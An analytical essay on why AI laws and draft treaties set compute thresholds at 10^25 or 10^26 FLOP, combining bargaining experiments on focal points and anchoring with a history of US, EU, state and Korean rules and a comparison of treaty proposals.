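Game theory gives a benchmark for how badly this can go. Suppose that matching on X pays the first player $5 and the second $6, and that matching on Y does the reverse. In what theorists call the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with odds that leave the other no reason to favour either option. If the first player chooses X with probability p, the second expects 6p from X and 5(1 − p) from Y. These are equal when p = 5/11. By the same reasoning, the second player chooses X with probability 6/11. The chance that they match is then:

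(5/11 × 6/11) + (6/11 × 5/11) = 60/121, or about 49.6%

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether larger prizes would make players try harder to coordinate. When the prizes were unequal, larger sums made no difference, and players matched about as often as the mixed equilibrium predicts, which is slightly less often than if they had tossed coins. Higher stakes alone don't seem to restore a focal point's power when prizes are unequal.

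Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) designed a game that separates the effect of unequal prizes from that of conflicting preferences. Players could still coordinate on a label when one of them would gain more than the other. Conflicting preferences were the main obstacle. This suggests that a threshold of 10^25 could remain just as strong a focal point even if one state benefited from it far more than another, provided that both preferred it to 10^26.

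How the game is presented also matters. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), players silently claimed valuable objects laid out between them. They tended to claim the objects nearest to them, even when this gave one player more than the other. People may accept an unequal result more easily when it looks like a natural division than when it is a bare choice between X and Y.

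### When the players can talk

Negotiators, unlike Crawford's players, can make and reject offers. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues studied open bargaining with 312 students at the University of East Anglia in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (2014). Two players at separate computers saw a grid showing each player's base and several discs worth a few pounds each. They had 90 seconds to claim discs, drop claims and accept a division. If both still claimed the same disc at the end, neither got anything. The positions of the discs didn't affect the rules, but they suggested an obvious division in which each player took the discs on her own side.

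The table combines the results from two rounds of the experiment, with 156 pairs in each game.

| Discs on the two sides | Pairs that reached the division suggested by position | Pairs that reached the reverse division | Pairs in which neither player got anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 155 (equal shares) | not applicable | 1 |
| £6 and £5 | 100 | 51 | 5 |
| £8 and £3 | 64 | 52 | 37 |

(Three pairs in the last game ended with some other division.)

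When the discs were worth £6 and £5, the player nearer the £6 disc got it about twice as often as the other player did. With £8 and £3, position no longer had a statistically significant effect, and almost a quarter of pairs got nothing. Position didn't cause those failures, since 32 of the 156 pairs also failed to divide £8 and £3 when both discs were in the middle of the grid. The other games fit this pattern less well. Position had a significant effect in one game where the fairest full division was £7 and £4, but not in some games where it was £6 and £5.

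Position also did little to make players accept a more unequal division than necessary. In two games, a split based on position would have given the players £8 and £3, although they could have divided the same discs into £6 and £5. None of the 72 pairs in either game agreed to the £8 and £3 split. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review, distinguishes focal points that depend on labels from those that depend on payoffs, such as equal shares. In Isoni and colleagues' experiment, players usually put payoffs first, and the label only helped to decide who got the larger share.

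Labels might have more influence in treaty talks than in the experiments, because a state's gains from a threshold are harder to read than the number on a disc. Two delegations may disagree about which threshold would be fair, so fairness is less likely to settle the choice before they consider precedent. However, they could easily mistake a midpoint between their proposals for an equal division of the gains.

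Isoni and colleagues found that focal points mattered most when players agreed quickly. This is nearly the opposite of Schelling's argument that they would matter most at a deadline, when negotiators can no longer reply and must guess each other's final move. Of the 14 cases in which position favoured one player, the advantage was significant in eight among pairs who agreed within the first minute, but in only one among the other pairs. Players who hadn't agreed by then were usually each demanding the larger share and waiting for the other to back down. A familiar threshold may therefore help most with states that want a quick agreement, and do little in an all-night final session.

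### From students to delegations

None of the people in these experiments was a diplomat negotiating a treaty. Of the 374 effects that Petrowsky and colleagues pooled, 366 came from laboratory studies, classroom exercises or written scenarios, and 357 came from one-off negotiations. Most of the studies used Western participants, which especially limits their use in predicting how China would respond.

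Delegations will probably resist anchors better than students do. They have months to prepare, technical staff who can produce their own estimates, and instructions that set a target before the other side speaks. Galinsky and Mussweiler found that thinking about a target protects a negotiator from the other side's anchor. But the officials who write those instructions may already be anchored themselves. An American team that grew used to 10^26 at home could adjust carefully for the EU's opening offer without ever questioning the 10^26 figure.

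By contrast, the Program on Negotiation's *Making the first move* notes that first offers have a strong effect when a situation is very ambiguous, as the choice of a licensing threshold is. The doubling estimated above is probably too high for a well-prepared delegation, but the right figure is unlikely to be zero.

For focal points, preparation matters less than whether the states want the same thing. Robert Sugden, one of Isoni's co-authors, suggests in the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) that focal points may have worked between superpowers. He thinks the United States and the Soviet Union each tacitly gave way in the other's sphere of influence, in Hungary in 1956 and later in the Cuban missile crisis. This is an interpretation of history rather than a test. Spheres of influence also give each side something,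 which a single threshold can't do.

The result from Crawford and colleagues matters most for the AI figures because 10^25 and 10^26 favour different states, and in the laboratory a one-dollar difference in payoffs was enough to disrupt coordination. If states only needed to pick some threshold and didn't care which, the experiments suggest they would easily settle on a well-known number.

Being able to talk would help negotiators reach a deal. When the gap was only £1, nearly all of Isoni's pairs reached one, whether or not position favoured one of them. But position favoured only one player at a time. If each side has its own well-known figure, the games with the discs in the middle may be a closer comparison, because neither player had an advantage and late deals depended on who gave way first. The two figures might then largely cancel out, and the threshold would depend on which state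 could more easily wait.

States could also try to remove the conflict. In the previous section's example, a guarantee of quick licensing decisions made State L willing to accept 10^25. If a stronger guarantee made L prefer 10^25 to 10^26, both states would want the same figure. The experiment by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng suggests that they could then settle on it even if one gained much more than the other.

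## How the two figures spread through national and state law

Most people in those experiments were students with a few pounds at stake. Legislators setting compute thresholds since 2023 have faced a similar choice with real consequences, and each could see what the others had written. Their laws are therefore a rough test of how a well-known number affects people who have to pick one.

If 10^26 acted as an anchor, later figures should cluster around it, with some at 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. If legislators worked out the figure for themselves, it should have changed as training runs grew. If they all relied on the same advisers, they might have reached the same figure without looking at each other's laws.

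| Rule or proposal | Status | Compute figure | Main added conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Revoked | Over 10^26 | Over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | In force | Over 10^25 | The European Commission can add smaller models |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | Over 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million |
| US AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Rescinded | 10^26 | Only models with unpublished parameters |
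| California SB 53, September 2025 | Law | Over 10^26 | Most duties need $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Law | Over 10^26 | $500 million in revenue |
| South Korea's AI decree, 2026 | In force | 10^26 | Counts cumulative training compute |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Approved | 10^26 | Only the largest developers; outside audits |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending | None | Over $5 million on a model and $100 million in a year |
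| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Proposal | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending |

Every main compute figure in the table is exactly 10^25 or exactly 10^26.

### An example in an appendix

The number 10^26 appeared in a policy paper a few months before it appeared in an official document. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart, Leung and colleagues (2023) discussed how a regulator might tell in advance which models could be dangerous. In an appendix, they said they had no "definite recommendation", but that one simple option was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". They also suggested exempting models below that figure, so that academics and small developers could be sure the rules didn't apply to them. They estimated in a footnote that a 10^26 FLOP training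 run would cost nearly $100 million or more.

Anderljung and colleagues thought no broadly capable model of the time was dangerous enough to need regulating, which favoured a threshold higher than any developer had reached. Their appendix doesn't derive 10^26 from any evidence about danger. To allow for better training methods, they suggested the threshold could fall by formula as new models did better on standard tests. Later legislators used the number without the formula.

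President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes it as the first real-world example of a compute threshold. The order required the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the department did so, the duty applied to any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", a figure that had started as an illustration. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this threshold a placeholder.

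The order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. Its drafters may well have read *Frontier AI Regulation*, since Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI and Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind helped write it, and the White House was consulting both companies that year. But anyone looking in 2023 for a round number above the training compute of every existing model would probably have picked 10^26 too, so the shared figure is weak evidence that the drafters copied it from the paper.

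### Why the EU chose a lower number

EU negotiators agreed on their rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed the order. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American threshold as a benchmark for the negotiators, but they chose a number ten times lower.

The EU's drafters seem to have wanted the law to cover models already on the market. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed it, and the next power of ten down is 10^25. The European Commission said at the time that this figure captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The drafters of the American order were aiming at the next generation of models, so they rounded up to 10^26. Heim and Koessler note that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above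 that threshold.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts thresholds in the same way, with 10^24 FLOP below the frontier, 10^25 at it and 10^26 above it. It treats the lowest as the most cautious but also the most likely to create unnecessary work. On this view, a legislature picks a threshold by deciding which generation of models to start with, without needing a foreign example.

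The EU's number also has a different legal effect. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings it under the Act's rules on systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider seven criteria, including the model's number of parameters, training data, test results and number of users. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that passing 10^25 is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the EU's systemic-risk rules to apply, whereas the order's placeholder covered all models above 10^26 and no others. CSIS reports that the EU also has a lower tier, with basic duties on documentation and copyright starting at 10^23.

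The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but it doesn't appear to have done so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, still gives 10^25 as the EU threshold. It also mentions a recommendation to raise the figure to 10^26 and review it periodically, and notes that the Act has no automatic formula for updates.

### SB 1047 and the order's wording

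State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill went much further than the executive order. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut the model down, and later they would have needed an annual outside audit. It still wasn't a licensing law, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) emphasized.

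The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) show that its drafters worked from the order's text. The bill uses 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a slightly odd phrase that also appears in the order. Its definition of a computing cluster uses the same two figures as the order's, networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Two sets of drafters are unlikely to have chosen that combination independently.

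The drafters then spent months changing the criteria that accompanied the 10^26 figure. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model expected to perform about as well as a 10^26 model from 2024, which would have kept the law up to date as methods improved. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost test, so the bill covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute.

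That change reversed how the definition would drift over time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the May version guarded against covering too few models as algorithms improved, while the final version guarded against covering too many as compute got cheaper. At Jack Clark's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 cost about $104 million, so the cost test excluded almost nothing. On the newer B200 chips, the same run costs about $85 million by the estimate given earlier, so a developer using them would have needed roughly 1.2 × 10^26 operations for the bill to apply.

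The enrolled bill covers anyone who fine-tunes a covered model with at least "three times 10^25" operations at a cost of over $10 million. CSIS mistakenly gives the fine-tuning threshold as 10^25, perhaps because 10^25 operations cost roughly $10 million in 2024, while three times as many cost about $31 million.

This fine-tuning threshold is the only number in these laws that looks like a product of anchoring. The drafters had no precedent for it and set it at a little under a third of the number they already had. But nobody seems to have published a reason for the choice, and later state laws didn't repeat it.

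From 2027, a state agency would have reset both compute figures every year, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### The number outlives the order

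In January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule. Among other things, it restricted exports of the parameters of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had already made the parameters public. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 that same month, and in May his Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule.

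By July 2025, 10^26 FLOP had little legal force anywhere in the United States, and no lasting law contained it. Still, people writing about AI law already treated it as a standard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported that month that it had "emerged as a standard for additional scrutiny".

The 10^26 figure became state law in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", which repeats the order's odd phrase. It also counts later fine-tuning and other modifications toward the total, a question the order left open.

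SB 53 requires developers above both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers who meet only the compute test must still publish a high-level transparency report. CSIS's description of the law as covering only companies above the revenue line is therefore slightly too narrow. California's Department of Technology can advise on changing the law's scope, but only the legislature can change it.

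An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP that cost at least $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a larger model, if they cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the legislators were reacting to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. They later dropped the distillation rule and the $100 million test, and the final version uses California's combination of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses the same combination.

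Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The state's House passed it unanimously in May, and Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The bill contains the same transparency requirements as the California and New York laws, but also requires developers to hire outside auditors to check that they are following their own safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

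South Korea is the most informative case for a treaty because, as a sovereign state, it could have chosen either number. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of very large systems to assess and reduce risks, and leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 FLOP. In its official explanation, the government cited the American 10^26 standard, although Trump had already revoked the order that contained it and the EU's 10^25 threshold was by then binding law across 27 countries.

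This suggests that a number can serve as a reference point without legal force, much as Schelling's theory implies. But governments often cite precedents for decisions they made for other reasons. A higher threshold is easier on Korean developers, and an American example made that choice easier to defend.

### Laws without a compute figure

Michigan's HB 4668 has no FLOP threshold. It covers developers that spend more than $5 million on compute for a single model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous twelve months. CSIS suggests that the drafters were thinking of DeepSeek again, since its R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million, but DeepSeek ran hundreds of experiments while developing it and seems to have spent much more in total.

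At Clark's prices, $5 million pays for about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold. As compute gets cheaper, the same money buys more, so a dollar test gradually exempts larger models. A threshold set in operations avoids this problem, though the capability that a fixed number of operations represents still changes over time. Michigan's bill is still at an early stage, and New York dropped a similar $5 million test before its bill became law.

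The federal government has no threshold of its own. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the White House considered requiring a government review before release, but the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme, according to CSIS. That month Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senate talks had stalled by late September and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election.

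These drafts matter for a treaty because only the federal government can negotiate one. If Congress overrides the state laws and writes a different threshold, American negotiators would have little reason to defend 10^26.

### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's reply

Congress might well choose a different threshold, because Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, is now asking for 10^25. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework, written mainly for the US federal government, that covers developers of models above 10^25 FLOP if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

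The framework says these criteria reflect Anthropic's current understanding of how much training a dangerous model needs. It says this amount may fall, and suggests that a test based on capabilities might eventually make sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

Anthropic lowered its compute threshold even as the largest training runs grew and it proposed much heavier duties than those in SB 53. Developers would have to hire independent evaluators, and the framework discusses ways for an agency to stop the release of an unsafe model, either directly or through the courts. Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb was that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. Anthropic instead relies on financial tests to protect small companies, so it can set the compute threshold according to risk.

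In a June 2026 essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company had been wary of detailed legislation in 2023 and 2024. It could see that AI might become dangerous, but not exactly how, so early rules could easily have created pointless work. That explains why Anthropic now wants stronger rules, but not why it chose 10^25 FLOP. One possible reason is that the company already has to follow the EU's rules above that number, so using it in the United States would add little work for Anthropic.

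David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, is the most prominent critic. In October 2026 he wrote that an Anthropic-drafted bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP was circulating in Congress. He thought some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, after Amodei appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that the leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that smaller developers would find compliance costs harder to absorb than their larger rivals would, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

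Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer describes the frontier. Whether the bill would reach small firms depends mostly on its financial tests. If it keeps the ones in Anthropic's framework, a startup with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would be exempt however large its model. His word "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because a 10^25 FLOP training run costs roughly $10 million to $20 million, or 2% to 4% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million. Almost any AI company of that size could afford one, so the compute test would exclude very few of them. A successful company with an unremarkable model would face the same duties as OpenAI.

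The compute figure therefore matters less in Anthropic's proposal than the argument about it suggests, because the proposal also relies on financial tests. Those tests make the proposal hard to transfer to a treaty. A government or military laboratory may have no revenue, and inspectors who can count chip-hours would also have to examine a foreign company's accounts. If negotiators had to drop the financial tests, 10^25 on its own would be open to the objection that Sacks makes.

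Sacks also objects to requiring approval for models, whatever the threshold. In August 2026, Fortune's *David Sacks Says Anthropic's Dario Amodei Wants a DMV for AI* quoted his warnings of long queues for testing and of a handicap against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". As a counterexample, the article cites San Francisco, which still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they face plenty of regulation. A treaty that bound China would remove the handicap but not the queues, which would be longer at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP than at 10^26.

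### Anchoring, shared advisers or independent reasoning

Independent reasoning explains the origin of the two numbers well, since the EU and the United States were aiming at different generations of models. The EU's choice also counts against a strong anchoring effect, since its negotiators knew the American number and didn't visibly move towards it, although they may have considered an even lower one.

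This explanation fits the later state laws less well. If state legislators had followed the executive order's reasoning in 2025 or 2026 and set a threshold above the largest existing models, they would probably have chosen 10^27, because some developers had already passed 10^26. They may instead have adopted the EU's reasoning and tried to cover the leading models of the day, which by then meant a threshold of about 10^26. The compute figures alone can't rule this out.

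The other numbers that appear with 10^26 are better evidence that legislators copied a whole template, since legislators working independently would hardly have agreed on all of them. A $500 million revenue test, which no scaling law implies, appears in the California, New York and Massachusetts texts and in Anthropic's proposal. CSIS reports that SB 53 lowered the minimum number of deaths in the definition of a catastrophe from 100 to 50, and that the New York, Illinois and Massachusetts texts then did the same.

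CSIS argues that the frameworks are similar because they developed in parallel and the same people worked on them, not because the EU exported its rules to the United States. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another working group on the code and helped write the report on AI policy that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Many of the same campaign groups and companies took part on both sides of the Atlantic, and state legislators coordinated with each other.

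This explains the shared method well. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* observes that training compute is the most common way for laws to define frontier models, and the laws also agree on safety frameworks and risk assessments. But this can't explain the numbers, because the same advisers were active in Brussels and Sacramento and the thresholds there still differ by a factor of ten. South Korea is also hard to explain this way, because its officials weren't part of the circle that CSIS describes and they cited the American standard itself.

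Anchoring in the psychological sense is the explanation with the least support. People in the anchoring experiments moved part of the way towards the number they had seen, but apart from SB 1047's fine-tuning figure, these laws contain no such in-between numbers. A preference for powers of ten could hide a partial pull, since a legislator who first favoured 10^27 and was drawn down to 4 × 10^26 might then round to 10^26. But Anthropic had worked with 10^26 for years and had endorsed a law that used it, and it still moved by a factor of ten when it thought the risks had changed.

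The rest of the spread looks more like convergence on a focal point. State legislators had little reason to prefer different numbers and good reason to match, because companies had been complaining to Congress about having to follow several sets of rules. In the experiments, people whose interests didn't conflict also settled easily on whichever option stood out.

Industry pressure probably helped decide which option survived. The stricter additions never became law. These included SB 1047's shutdown requirement, New York's rule on distilled models, and a clause in SB 53 that would have let California's attorney general propose covering smaller developers. A threshold of 10^26 with a high revenue test affects very few companies, and some of them supported it. Its success in state law is therefore weak evidence that countries with opposing interests would accept it as the threshold for a licence.

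Both thresholds may change. The recommendation to raise the EU's threshold would bring it to 10^26, and Anthropic's proposal would lower the American one to 10^25. If only one were adopted, the EU and the United States would have the same figure before any treaty talks began, and that figure would be a much stronger focal point than either number is now. If both were adopted, the thresholds would still differ, but the EU's would be the higher one.

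## The figures used in draft AI treaties

Several draft AI treaties start oversight at 10^25 FLOP, but none uses 10^26 as the threshold for oversight or a ban. The researchers and campaigners who write these drafts have been less inclined to copy than the American state legislators who needed a compute threshold, most of whom took 10^26 from earlier texts.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four name no threshold because they focus on ways to check compliance rather than on a complete treaty. The paper summarizes the other four, with some simplification, as follows: one bans training above 10^25 FLOP, one monitors it above 10^22 and bans it above 10^24, and two license it from 10^25 and ban it above 10^27.

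### What the originals propose

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the source of the supposed ban at 10^25 FLOP, proposes that governments be able to halt large training runs everywhere at once, but it doesn't say that the halt should begin at 10^25. It cites 10^25 as a figure that often appears in other proposals, and says that crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny". The same sentence gives 10^20 FLOP/s, the speed in Executive Order 14110, as a typical limit for a computing cluster, so it combines a European figure for total compute with an American figure for speed. The paper clearly treats existing laws as something to build on, but it is poor evidence that anyone wants to prohibit training at 10^25.

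*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes banning training above 10^27 FLOP, a limit chosen because it was more than any AI system had used by March 2025. The 10^26 figure in the American order seems to have been chosen the same way. If David Sacks is right that the leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP, they are already at about Aguirre's limit.

Aguirre sets 10^25 FLOP as the threshold at which developers should report their compute and register the training run. He describes the American order's registration rule at 10^26 as a slightly weaker version of his own. He connects 10^25 to hardware and doesn't credit the EU for the figure. A cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s, the speed at which his other reporting duty begins, would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^25 operations.

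The other proposal with a ban at 10^27 FLOP is *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it requires a licence starting at 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre endorses the plan but thinks it would take more political will than his own, because it would put all frontier development under a single international body.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest limits. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models, because developers have published the parameters of many large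 models and nobody can take them back.

Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit all its training code and data in advance. Inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the facility, must then approve the run in writing. This is a licence that either government can refuse, although Koopmanschap and Barten call it monitoring. Licensing therefore begins at a thousandth of the EU's figure and a ten-thousandth of the American one. Aguirre's requirement at 10^25, which Koopmanschap and Barten call licensing, is mostly a duty to report. He does propose licences, but they depend on what a system can do, not on its total compute.

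### Why MIRI went below existing law

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the fullest explanation of any treaty number. Its starting point is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws don't help much, because they predict a model's errors rather than its real-world abilities, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also thinks that current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research.

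Delay is another reason for a low number. MIRI expected an agreement to take effect one or two years after it wrote, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that had needed 9 × 10^24. That is close to the EU's figure of 10^25, so two years of progress would account for almost all of the numerical gap between MIRI's ban and the AI Act. They differ much more in legal effect, since the EU lets developers train above its threshold.

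If nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous, caution alone can't settle where to set the limit, because 10^23 FLOP is safer than 10^24 and 10^22 is safer still. MIRI accepts that a very low limit would sacrifice a lot of useful AI, and it seems to have chosen the first round number below the compute used for models near the state of the art. Scher and colleagues describe 10^24 as slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU's drafters had apparently chosen their threshold in much the same way, by rounding down from the compute used for GPT-4.

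Practical limits explain the lower threshold better. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. An owner could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but breaking the ban would take much longer.

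MIRI acknowledges that ease of monitoring is a reason to set higher thresholds. Inspectors are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips performing a run of 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips performing one of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI chose to give this reason little weight, and says it isn't committed to its specific numbers.

The EU and California thresholds came up only after MIRI had published its explanation, when a reader pointed out in the online discussion that 10^24 is far below what either regards as advanced, and predicted resistance for that reason. The reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility, not safety. The MIRI author agreed, and replied that the post had concentrated on the safety analysis. A government delegation couldn't set the political question aside so easily, because if it proposed 10^24, it would have to explain why a treaty should start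 at a tenth of the lower legal figure. Nobody would ask it to justify 10^25 in the same way.

### Have the drafts moved towards the law?

An earlier review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025), cited the EU and American thresholds as precedents for a treaty but found that treaty proposals generally set lower ones. Its examples were 10^21 FLOP from Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10^23 from Tolga Bilge, 10^24 from Robert Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI.

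The dates weaken this finding. Trager and colleagues published their proposal in August 2023, before either legal figure existed. Miotti (2023) published his and Wasil's draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed the executive order and about five weeks before the EU agreed on its rules. These drafters are unlikely to have considered the legal figures and rejected them. PauseAI's 2024 proposal, which came after the EU had settled on 10^25, uses the same number.

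Miotti and Bilge later proposed much higher thresholds in *A Narrow Path*, first published in 2024. Miotti's 2023 draft regulated models from 10^21 FLOP and banned them above 10^24. The 2025 version of *A Narrow Path*, which Koopmanschap and Barten used, starts oversight at 10^25 and the ban at 10^27. The EU's law may have made 10^25 look like the obvious place to start, but there was good reason to raise the thresholds anyway, because models had grown and a rule starting at 10^21 would have covered a huge number of harmless ones.

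MIRI's draft, published later in 2025, ignored the EU's figure and went back to very low numbers. Some other drafts written since the EU's decision begin oversight at that figure. In their own proposed treaty, Scholefield and colleagues would leave it to national AI safety institutes to set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it.

### Where oversight begins and where bans begin

The table leaves out Al Ramiah and colleagues, who don't commit themselves to a number.

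| Draft | Oversight begins at | What happens there | Ban above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | 10^24 | Licence | No figure listed |
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10^21 | Safeguards such as outside audits | 10^24 |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| PauseAI, 2024 | 10^25 | Test results decide whether work can continue | No figure listed |
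| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 version | 10^25 | Licence | 10^27 |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25 | Reporting and registration | 10^27 |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 | Approval by US and Chinese inspectors | 10^24 |

Three of the seven drafts begin oversight at 10^25 FLOP, and the other four begin it lower. None of the five bans is set at either legal figure, 10^25 or 10^26. Bilge's threshold is the only one that isn't a power of ten, and it is slightly above the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4. The drafts that explain their bans set them just above or just below existing models, and a number that legislators chose for a reporting rule in 2023 doesn't help with that choice.

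Three of the seven drafts start at 10^25, but they may reflect only one or two independent decisions, because the drafters know each other's work. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path*, and someone from PauseAI helped write the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Barten also worked on both of the comparisons used here.

These people are researchers and advocates who don't negotiate for any government. Most of them worry that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, so they have an obvious reason to prefer the lower of two respectable numbers. That alone could explain why nobody chose 10^26. They also don't have to win over a state whose companies would need the licences, so they can write down what they want and don't need a focal point. The drafts are therefore better evidence of which numbers seem natural to people who think about AI treaties than of what governments would agree to. Among those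 who have written since 2023, that number is most often 10^25.

### A treaty with both numbers

Five of the seven drafts have at least two tiers, which attach different duties to different amounts of compute. No draft pairs 10^25 with 10^26, but negotiators could easily do so. For example, a treaty could require developers to notify an international body of any training run above 10^25 FLOP and to obtain a licence for any run above 10^26.

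A developer planning a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to do anything. Meta would have had to give notice before training Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but could have started without waiting for a reply. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have to wait for approval.

Both numbers would remain, but with different legal duties attached. Requiring a notice above 10^25 FLOP is less than the AI Act already demands, so European regulators would gain little power at home. The United States would have to accept a licence requirement above 10^26 FLOP, a much heavier duty than the reporting, testing and security rules that Heim and Koessler list for Executive Order 14110.

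The two invented states in the bargaining example could still reach a deal this way. A licence threshold of 10^26 FLOP suits State L, which has the leading developers, but is twice State F's limit. F set that limit assuming it would learn nothing about smaller runs. If developers had to give notice of runs from 10^25 FLOP, F would know who was training what and have some warning before a developer moved up to a larger run. The states have a deal if F will accept the higher threshold in exchange for this information. L would probably agree to the notices, since they would require some paperwork from its companies but wouldn't delay them.

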